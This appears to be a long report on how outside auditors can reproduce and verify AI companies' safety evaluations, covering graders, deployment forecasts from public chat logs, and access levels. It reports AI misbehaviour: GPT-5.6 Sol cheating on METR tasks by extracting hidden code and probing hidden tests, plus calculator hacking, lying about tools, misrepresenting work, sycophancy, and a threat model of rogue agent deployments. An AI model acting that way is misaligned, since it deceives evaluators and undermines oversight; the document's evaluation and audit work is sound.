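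Researchers suggest testing a new grader with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before relying on it. If the scores have bunched together, the team should not use the new grader. If the examples rank in a different order than before, the team should regrade everything. If all the scores have simply shifted, the team can adjust for the shift. This advice did not come from safety tests, but an auditor could do the same with a few hundred answers that people have already labelled.

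### Tracing a difference

An auditor who finds a gap between results should change one part of the test at a time. Several of the checks can be done with only the saved answers.

| Possible cause | Check | Result in the example if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Have the company run its grader on the auditor's saved answers | Flags fall from 38 to about 24 |
| Counting rules | Recalculate both rates with each team's rules for errors and unclear answers | The two rates move together under either set of rules |
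| Prompts | Run a sample of the company's own prompts | The rate on them is near 1.2% |
| Model or safeguards | Repeat the fingerprint test and compare the share of blocked requests | The fingerprints or the shares differ |
| Chance | Run more prompts from the same pool | The gap shrinks |

The auditor should conclude that the results agree within the margin, that they differ, or that the test was inconclusive. The report should include both raw results, the margin and the date it was set, the graders' error rates, and any correction. Reporting only the corrected 1.2% would hide that the agreement depends entirely on an estimate of how often the auditor's grader raises false alarms.

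Agreement would show that the company's figure can be reproduced, but not that the test measures safety. Both teams drew prompts from the same pool and applied the same rule, so a type of harm missing from the pool would be missing from both results. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared the rankings of 12 models on four benchmarks and found no more agreement than between random orders. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of the benchmarks and the safest on a third. An auditor could accurately repeat any one of the four and still learn little about how the models would rank on the others.

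### The Anthropic and OpenAI exercise

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its external filters for the other, and they exchanged results before publishing in August. Neither tried to reproduce a figure the other had published, so the exercise could show whether a model behaved well under a competitor's tests but not whether an earlier result was correct.

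Anthropic's account is Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. In the largest part of the exercise, a Claude model played the user and invented situations meant to provoke bad behaviour, in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Another Claude model scored the transcripts without being told which model it was judging. OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's models on most measures, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests. All the models were sometimes sycophantic, but Anthropic said that all except o3 struggled with it.

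Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little, because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting instructions. Their harness, built for Claude, also handled tools in a way unfamiliar to OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts. Anthropic thinks these problems made some of the most complex tests hard to interpret but had little effect on the results for misuse and sycophancy.

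OpenAI (2025) had a grading problem much like the one in the worked example. It tested 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations designed to get around a model's training. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI concluded that grader errors accounted for most of the gap. The grader tended to recognise blunt refusals but mark subtler ones as failures. In one case, a landlord wanted to discriminate, and the grader failed Opus 4 for responding with an explanation of how to screen tenants lawfully. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude.

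OpenAI also cautioned against exact comparisons because it knew its own models far better than Anthropic's. In another test, the testers had found the attacks by working against particular models and then replayed them on the others, which may have different weaknesses. Bowman and colleagues expect exercises like this to remain a small part of their safety testing because of the amount of coordination involved. They think publishing test materials could reach more outside evaluators. It would also let those evaluators repeat the tests.

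### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 50% reliability. OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version without certain safeguards, along with access to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On another it used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. METR's result depended heavily on how it chose to count these attempts.

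| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Another team could follow its standard method, get 11 hours again, and still not know what Sol can do. Excluding the attempts where the model cheated didn't help, because that removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and of the harness's instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so a second team might see a different amount of cheating.

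METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the general trend in AI progress. This was a reasonable use of the evidence, but it relied more on OpenAI's own figures than the planned measurement would have.

### Rankings and automated auditors

A ranking of models can look more certain than it is. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt, then repeatedly resampled the prompts to see whether the ranking held. The model in last place stayed there in 99% of the samples, but the top two each kept their places in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. Sarkar's task was unrelated to safety, but Zhang's safety test showed a similar pattern. DeepSeek V3 remained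 the least safe of the six models under every wording of the grader's instructions Zhang tried, while models in the middle often changed places.

Sarkar also found that the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models within ten weeks, so nobody could repeat the study in full. Auditors should plan the repetition before the first result appears, or get the company to promise to keep the tested version available.

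Automated audits are harder to repeat than fixed-prompt tests because an AI model makes up the test as it goes along. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, studied Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario, the model under test responds, and other models score the transcript from 1 to 10. In tests of coding agents, they varied the background material given to the auditor and ran about 20 audits for each combination of models and material.

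When the auditor had a real codebase to make its scenarios more realistic, the average reward-hacking score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one auditor-target pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two pairs already scored close to the minimum. Giving the auditor transcripts of the target model's earlier behaviour raised the score for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that increase also appeared when the auditor received only the summary of a related benchmark, which suggests the description of the behaviour mattered more than the transcripts. The researchers found no consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions.

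Petri can still find failures that nobody thought to write a prompt for. But a company and an outsider may report different failure rates for the same model because they gave Petri's auditor model different material. The protocol has to include everything the auditor model receives, and the team should repeat the whole audit several times instead of only regrading the transcripts.

### Reviewing the method when a rerun costs too much

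When a test is too expensive to repeat, outsiders can review its method, as they did for gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how researchers retrained the model in biology using web browsing and in cybersecurity using hacking exercises.

METR (2025), one of the reviewers, received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the same method on an older model, o4-mini. After meeting with the researchers, it made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI then ran the main experiments on gpt-oss.

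During the review, METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the experts. In response, OpenAI fixed problems that had made models look better than they were and ran all the models again. It also added deliberately flawed biology procedures to the training data, so that the retrained model would have practised this kind of task.

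OpenAI said it had incorporated nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted eight, perhaps because it classed one urgent request as only partly met. METR had asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model's capability counts as "High", the level at which OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. METR could therefore judge how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, but not what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

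OpenAI also set the limits of the review. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was wise. A reviewer has to trust that the company carried out the experiment as described. Where possible, the auditor should repeat one of the parts that need fewer resources, such as scoring the saved answers to a single benchmark, to check some of the published numbers.

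## Estimating real-world failure rates without the company's data

An auditor who exactly reproduces a company's violation rate on a test set still doesn't know how often the product breaks the same rules in real use. On OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content in 6.7% of cases and disallowed graphic violence in 16.9%. In real ChatGPT conversations, the rates were about 0.11% and 0.014% of replies. The test rate was about 61 times the real one for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for violence, so no single factor converts test rates into real ones. The test found no failures on extremism, but about 5 in every 100,000 real replies broke the extremism rule.

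These figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers. Their method, Deployment Simulation, forecasts a model's real-world failure rates before release. It normally needs private conversations, but OpenAI also tried it with public ones that outsiders can download.

### From old conversations to a forecast

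The company starts with recent conversations between its users and an earlier model. It picks user messages at random and cuts each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product. Suppose a user sent GPT-5.2 four messages about a tax form. GPT-5.4 receives those four messages and GPT-5.2's first three answers, and writes its own fourth answer, which the user never sees.

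Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. The researchers add any important ones to their list, write grading instructions for each category and then leave them unchanged. The share of replies the grader flags is the forecast. If it flags 12 of 100,000 replies for harassment, the company expects about 12 in every 100,000 after release. Once the model is public, the company runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the rates.

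The forecast is a failure rate per reply. At 12 failures per 100,000 replies, a 20-reply conversation would have about a 0.24% chance of containing at least one failure, if failures were independent.

Because the openings come from real users, the model has few clues that anyone is testing it. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost all samples from conventional tests.

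### How the forecasts compared with real traffic

Williams and colleagues measure error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller, so forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of 2 if the real rate is 10. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the median error was 1.5× and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

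The simulation did best on large changes. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and OpenAI's difficult prompts predicted 7.

For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer in 8 of 11 categories. Those categories matter most for a release decision, but the company can't know in advance which ones they will be.

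The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher than forecast. To find the cause, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on conversation openings from its own traffic, which removed any difference in what users had asked. Most of the error remained, so the cause was mainly differences between the simulated product and the real one. Outsiders will probably find these differences harder to remove because they know less about how OpenAI runs ChatGPT.

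The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also only partly made in advance. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. Afterwards the team found and corrected two errors, both of which had favoured its method, so the final comparison was no longer blind. Williams and colleagues disclose all of this, which is more than most system cards do.

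### Replacing private traffic with WildChat

The outsider's version uses WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, offered the chatbots free to people who agreed that their conversations could be published. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports that WildChat contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that these users were probably more technical than average, because the chatbots were on Hugging Face. The original answers show only how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved, so the outsider removes the last answer from each conversation and has the model under test write a replacement.

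An outsider can't check whether the resulting failure rate resembles the real one, but OpenAI can. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies. GPT-5 graded the replies for 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and self-harm, and 8 kinds of misalignment, such as lying about tools. They compared the results with real rates from roughly 200,000 or more production conversations for each model.

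Ninety-five percent of the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. If the forecast is 20 failures per 100,000 replies, the real rate could plausibly be as low as 2 or as high as 220. The real rates spanned a factor of about 10,000, so the forecasts are accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones. However, a forecast of 20 per 100,000 can't show that a product stays under a limit of, say, 30 per 100,000.

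The paper and the blog post give different average errors because Sheahan and Carroll added o3 and GPT-5 to the paper's three models.

| | Williams and colleagues (paper) | Sheahan and Carroll (blog post) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Average error, all categories | 2.44× (1.75× with recent private traffic) | No average; 95% of forecasts within 11× |
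| Misalignment categories, grader sees the reasoning | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| Misalignment categories, grader does not | 3.1× | 4.0× |
| Comparing models | Better of two models identified 63.9% of the time | Average rank correlation of 0.57 |

In the paper, estimates made without the model's raw reasoning were only slightly less accurate on average, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is encouraging because outsiders rarely get to read that reasoning. But for concealed uncertainty, in which a model presents a guess as a fact, the error grew about threefold.

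WildChat is less reliable for comparing models. For each category, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models by their WildChat rates and again by their real rates. The average correlation between the two rankings over 18 categories was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The paper's 63.9% is better than chance, but an auditor who used WildChat to declare one model safer than another would often be wrong. WildChat can still reveal failures specific to one model. When tested on it, GPT-5.1, the model that introduced calculator hacking, showed the problem at about the rate OpenAI had seen in real use.

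The forecasts were worst for six misalignment categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents: misrepresenting finished work, promising background work, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. They report errors about 37 times larger in these categories than in the others, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6×. An error measured this way is never below 1×, so the six would have to average at least 37×, and all eight misalignment categories at least 28×. A few enormous misses could explain the gap if one figure is a plain average and the other a geometric one, but Sheahan and Carroll don't say how they calculated them, so it is uncertain how much worse the agent-related forecasts were.

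### The smallest rate a sample can detect

Suppose a model writes n replies and none of them fails. If each reply fails independently with probability p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 100,000 replies the bound is 0.003%. A perfectly clean run therefore cannot rule out a rate of about 0.003%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day in a product that writes 100 million replies a day (an invented figure).

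Sheahan and Carroll write that their sample can estimate rates down to 0.001%, but that is only one failure in 100,000, and the 95% confidence interval for a single observed failure runs from about 0.00003% to 0.006%.

Several real-world failure rates are close to this limit. In production, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers about self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies and reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2. Even if WildChat matched real use perfectly, 100,000 replies would include between one and eight self-harm failures about 95% of the time. If one model had four failures and another had eight, the difference could easily be due to chance.

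Finding a failure that nobody has defined takes more data than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 conversations, their detection threshold was 0.00286%, compared with a 3/n bound of about 0.0004% for a known failure.

Repeated prompts in WildChat raise the floor further. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found large families of near-identical prompts sent by automated programs, and kept at most five with the same first 100 characters. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that removing frequently repeated queries from a larger edition of the collection cut about 1.02 million English conversations to 248,000. If only a quarter of an auditor's 100,000 openings were distinct, and all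 copies of an opening passed or failed together, the bound would be 0.012% instead of 0.003%. An auditor should remove the copies before drawing the sample and state how many distinct openings remain.

Ruling out a failure that occurs once in ten million replies would take about 30 million clean replies, far more than WildChat can supply. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing more openings that are likely to cause trouble, then weighting the results to correct for the choice. They have not yet tried it, and it would still miss dangers that arise only when a model gains new abilities or tools. Tests in which people try to provoke rare and severe failures are still necessary.

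### Old questions and a grader from OpenAI

The method worked moderately well despite WildChat's age, but only for ChatGPT models released up to March 2026. People in 2023 weren't asking chatbots to manage their inboxes, and about 67% of the conversations Sheahan and Carroll sampled had no more than two user messages. In 3%, the user sent only a greeting. The method could become less accurate as people's use of AI moves further from the sample. Williams and colleagues add that WildChat may predict OpenAI's models better than other companies', since its users were talking to OpenAI's models.

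Newer collections of chats have other problems. WildChat-4.8M runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in activity late in the period and used only conversations from before September 2024. WildChat's compilers also removed 1.54 million toxic conversations, almost a third of the total, from the public edition. Those conversations probably contain the openings most likely to draw disallowed content, so leaving them out would make a model look safer.

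ShareChat covers more companies. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes a release of 129,584 conversations, up to October 2025, that users of five chatbots chose to share publicly. But 94,086 of them come from ChatGPT and only 911 from Claude, and people may share mainly what they find funny or impressive. Neither collection appears to have a published comparison with private traffic like the one for WildChat.

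The grader is a more serious problem. GPT-5 graded both the WildChat replies and the production replies, so an error it makes equally often on both would not show up in the comparison. If it missed half of all failures in each set, the forecasts could match the measured production rates exactly even though both were half the true rates. The validation therefore tests whether WildChat is a fair substitute for private conversations, but not whether GPT-5 detects misbehaviour in its own company's models.

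Outsiders can use another grader, but at these rates, wrongly flagging even 1 in 10,000 harmless replies would produce more than twice as many false alarms as there are real self-harm failures. *RAW* (2026), a study of public chat logs, found that graders from OpenAI and the Allen Institute agreed only 89% of the time even on the simpler question of whether a reply is a refusal. Human reviewers should therefore check the flagged replies and a sample of the rest that is weighted towards risky topics.

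Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from different companies. They had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of categories. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. The WildChat and Petri rankings of those 11 models had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs, although Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some model names in the Petri results from release dates.

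The agreement between Petri and WildChat is surprising, because Petri uses invented, high-stakes scenarios and WildChat consists largely of short, ordinary chats. Results on WildChat may reflect a general tendency to behave safely that carries over to dangerous situations. Or ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals, may account for much of Petri's overall score. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. If newer models tend to do better on both tests, that trend alone would produce some of the agreement.

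Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have favoured OpenAI's other models. A competitor built Petri, so the match with that test suggests that any such bias didn't change the ranking much. Repeating the grading with o3 reversed only 5 of 105 pairs. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a grader from another developer would have been a better check. Agreement between two tests also doesn't establish agreement with real use, where WildChat's rankings were much less accurate.

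### Letting an auditor confirm the comparison

Outsiders cannot repeat the most important step, the comparison with production traffic, so readers have to trust OpenAI for the real rates. No other developer appears to have published such a comparison for its own models. OpenAI's rates also cover only part of its models' use, because Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, API traffic, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

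A company could make half of the comparison fully checkable. For each new model, it could publish the identifiers of the WildChat conversations it used, the model's replies, the settings and the grading instructions. An outsider could then regrade the replies or have the model write new ones, and compare the resulting failure rate with the company's, using a margin set in advance.

For the other half, the company and the auditor could exchange sealed results. Before release, the auditor runs the WildChat test and deposits its forecasts with a third party. After release, the company runs the agreed graders on a random sample of real replies and deposits the counts. The third party then reveals both sets together, so neither side can adjust its figures to match the other's. The auditor should choose a few of the categories, so that the company can't limit the comparison to those where it expects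 to do well. The method works only if the sample of real replies is random, which requires an audit of the company's records.

The company also has to keep its forecasting method unchanged long enough to check a forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says that OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since then. Running the old simulation alongside the new one for one more release would have solved this. OpenAI promised to make such checks a priority, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* does not list comparing forecasts with real traffic among the assignments for the company's new embedded assessors.

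### Public records of agents at work

Replaying an agent's task is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's next step depends on files, websites and other programs that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools. When the imitator had no extra help, a judge model shown a real continuation and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after OpenAI gave the imitator the original record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

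OpenAI later used a simulation to compare Astra with Sol on its staff's coding tasks, and that simulation scored 42.6% on the same kind of test. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness about 13 times as often as the original records did, although several models had produced those records. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use, since its staff work differently from its customers.

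Outsiders can now try something similar with public data. The largest collection is *AgentLogs* (2026), with 635,886 sessions in which coding agents worked on 40,565 popular GitHub projects. GitHub displays the session logs for public projects, so the researchers could collect them without asking developers to opt in. This avoids the bias of a volunteer sample, but nearly all the sessions come from one product, GitHub's Copilot agent.

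*SWE-chat* (2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs, and warns that early adopters may not be typical. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) studies 20,574 sessions from part of that collection and another public source. It describes how agents failed in the past, so an auditor would still have to replay the tasks with a new model.

Public code makes that replay easier because an auditor can often restore a project to its state at the time of the task, place the new model partway through the recorded session, and let it continue in an isolated copy. These collections don't include private company systems, with their passwords and customer data, where some of the worst failures would happen. Nobody appears to have checked forecasts from public agent logs against private traffic. GitHub, OpenAI or Anthropic could run that check for one of these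 collections, as OpenAI did for WildChat. Until one of them does, outsiders can use the logs to find failures but not to estimate how often they happen.

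## Giving auditors access while protecting secrets and user data

To compare a forecast with private traffic, an auditor needs either users' conversations or figures calculated from them. Other checks require a model with its safeguards switched off, or access to its internal workings. Rivals and criminals would also want these things, and few users expect an auditor to read their chats. The company and the auditor therefore have to agree on how much access each check needs and how to protect what the auditor sees.

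### What each step of access adds

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things a company can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

With black-box access, the auditor sends prompts and reads the answers. This access can go far beyond what a customer gets. Charnock and colleagues include the raw chain of thought, versions of the model from different points in training, a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse, and the ability to turn filters on and off. With these, an auditor can tell whether a model is unable to do something dangerous or only refuses to. But an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so black-box tests don't reliably find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a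 particular trigger.

Grey-box access adds some of the internals. The auditor may see the probability the model gave to each token, see how the filters responded to a prompt, or fine-tune the model (train it further on data the auditor chooses). Probabilities can greatly reduce the number of attempts an auditor needs. Suppose a model agrees to a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts. An auditor who sees only the answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it agree at least once. If the first word of the answer determines whether the model agrees, the probabilities for that word would reveal the risk in a single attempt. However, researchers have used such probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, which companies keep secret.

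White-box access adds the model's activations (the internal signals it produces as it processes a prompt), its gradients (which show how changes inside the model would affect its output), and full control over further training. An auditor can then look for signs of sandbagging that the answers alone might not reveal. White-box access also makes the model easier to copy, although the company can reduce this risk by keeping the weights (the numbers that make up the model) on its own servers. Charnock and colleagues write that outside evaluators have not yet tried white-box access on closed models, so the evidence for its benefits comes from models that anyone can download.

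*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the security risks of different kinds of access, drawing on consultation with 39 experts. It was written for the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support. It rates the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest, because an intruder could remove safety training or plant a backdoor. Giving the auditor a separate copy to modify would at least protect the product's users. Ordinary queries are rated among the least risky, but even these can help a rival train an imitation of the model. The ratings, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, are expert judgements rather than counts of real incidents.

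Companies can also share different amounts of information about their internal tests. The least a company can do is make a statement about them, as OpenAI once did when it assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. If the company describes its methods and sample sizes, an auditor can judge whether the tests were sound, and if it shares the full transcripts, the auditor can grade the answers again.

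Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week or less. That may be enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed. A longer evaluation takes up more of the company's staff time and may delay the release. The model can also change during the evaluation, so that the results apply to a version nobody will use.

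### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Charnock and colleagues combine these choices into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with raw reasoning, helpful-only versions and a filter switch | System prompt, outline of the training topics, statements about internal tests, how the filters work and perform | At least 20 business days |
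| AL2 | Token probabilities, fine-tuning, control of sampling, filter responses | Methods of the internal tests, settings used in the product | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All activations and gradients, custom training methods, direct access to the filters | Contents of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

Under the Code, access need only be "appropriate", which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match AL1, AL2 and AL3 to those three standards, but this is their own reading, which regulators may not share. They think companies could offer AL2 now.

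An evaluator who gets only a week of access falls short of AL1, whatever else the company provides. But the length of access does little to separate the lower levels, because Charnock and colleagues describe AL2 as offering a longer period than AL1 yet set the same minimum for both. A contract should therefore list the model versions, documents and days of access instead of just naming a level.

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues look similar but instead grade how confident an auditor can be in the findings. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates below are very uncertain.

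| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Basis for the findings | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests of one system, and largely the company's word for the rest | Gaps between written policy and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Mostly direct evidence, from a sample of systems and decisions | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
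| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Continuous access to all models, records and relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, tamper-evident records, checks of the hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Good access does not guarantee high assurance. Suppose a company gives a team AL3 access to one model for six weeks. The team may learn more about that model than any previous outsider, but its work would not amount to AAL-2 because it has not interviewed staff about release decisions and cannot say whether the company uses a more dangerous model internally.

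Researchers define levels of access differently. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores behind token probabilities, in black-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box. Two parties could therefore sign an agreement for "black-box access" and disagree about whether it covers logits.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

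### Matching access to the task

Black-box access is enough to repeat a prompt-set test if the company also supplies the full protocol. Token probabilities help confirm which model is answering, but sharing the weights would add a large risk for little benefit. The methods of an AAL-2 audit include interviews, a review of how the company made its decisions, and reproducing a sample of its tests.

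Testing a model without safeguards also needs only black-box access, but this access is more dangerous than the term suggests. Someone who steals a password for an unprotected model can immediately use the model for attacks, without knowing anything about its internals. METR (2026) puts passwords and keys for such models in the same sensitive category as those for unreleased models, well above those for public ones.

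An auditor needs no special access to the model to read production logs. Neither Charnock and colleagues nor Hurel and colleagues put users' conversations in a separate category, because both groups were concerned mainly with testing models. The main danger with these logs is to users' privacy, and the auditor can often work with a small sample or with totals.

Only a few questions, such as whether the model is hiding an ability, require access to its internals. The auditor can study the internals through an interface on the company's servers, but should allow more than 20 business days because the methods are still experimental.

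Which models an auditor can test may matter more than how much access the auditor has to each one. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information, including how they used the models internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluators concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. The evaluators could not have supported that conclusion by testing only the public products.

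### On-site work, limited accounts and totals

The simplest protection is for the auditor to work in the company's offices, so documents never leave the building. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could redact non-public information from their report.

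On-site work lets auditors see original records and question the people who wrote them, but it takes up a lot of the company's time, and the company may be able to watch what the auditors look at. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent such monitoring, because a company that sees the auditor's tests can prepare for them next time. They also suggest borrowing "clean teams" from company mergers, in which a few people see the confidential material and take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. This separation matters when auditors also work for the company's competitors.

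Least-privilege accounts let each person open only what their task requires. Hurel and colleagues add that credentials should expire automatically, since a forgotten account can give an intruder a way in long after the audit. Under a strict version of this that METR (2026) described in February, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and everybody refers to the model by an animal codename. Staff must also be careful about denying that they have access to a model, because a few denials could reveal by elimination which one they are testing. Such rules limit the damage from a leak and cause little more than inconvenience, but they add no evidence for the findings.

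Contracts can require auditors to keep secrets, delete data and report breaches. These terms deter carelessness but can't undo a leak. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

To protect user data, the company can keep the logs on its own servers and run queries that return only totals, such as the number of conversations last month that a grader flagged for self-harm. Totals can still expose people. If one query counts the flagged conversations among a firm's employees and another counts them for everyone except one employee, the difference is the number of that employee's conversations that were flagged.

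Differential privacy, which Hurel and colleagues include among their recommended protections, prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. The method guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any given answer by a factor of at most

e^ε

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For a simple count, the usual noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11 and the standard deviation is about 14. Suppose the true count is 1,200 flagged conversations in a million (all the counts here are invented). An error of 14 hardly changes the rate of 0.12%. If the true count is 6, the noise swamps it, so this method is poorly suited to rare and severe failures.

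Each further query weakens the protection. Fifty queries at an ε of 0.1 add up to an ε of 5, which means that including one conversation could change the probability of a given set of answers by a factor of up to about 148. The auditor can therefore ask only a limited number of questions. Unless the query counts each user only once, the guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time, and a person may have hundreds.

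Auditors can't tell from totals alone whether the logs are complete or whether the grader flagged the right conversations, so someone still has to read some of the conversations. A reasonable compromise is to use totals for most of the work and have a few auditors read a small random sample on site, with names and other identifying details removed.

### Enclaves, attested runs and cryptographic proofs

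When a custodian tests a closed model with secret prompts, the developer normally receives all the prompts. A secure enclave, a part of a computer that the machine's owner can't look into, could prevent this. As Irregular explains, the model inside works on unencrypted data and weights, but nobody outside can see them. The developer loads its model, the auditor loads the prompts and the grader, and only the agreed result comes out.

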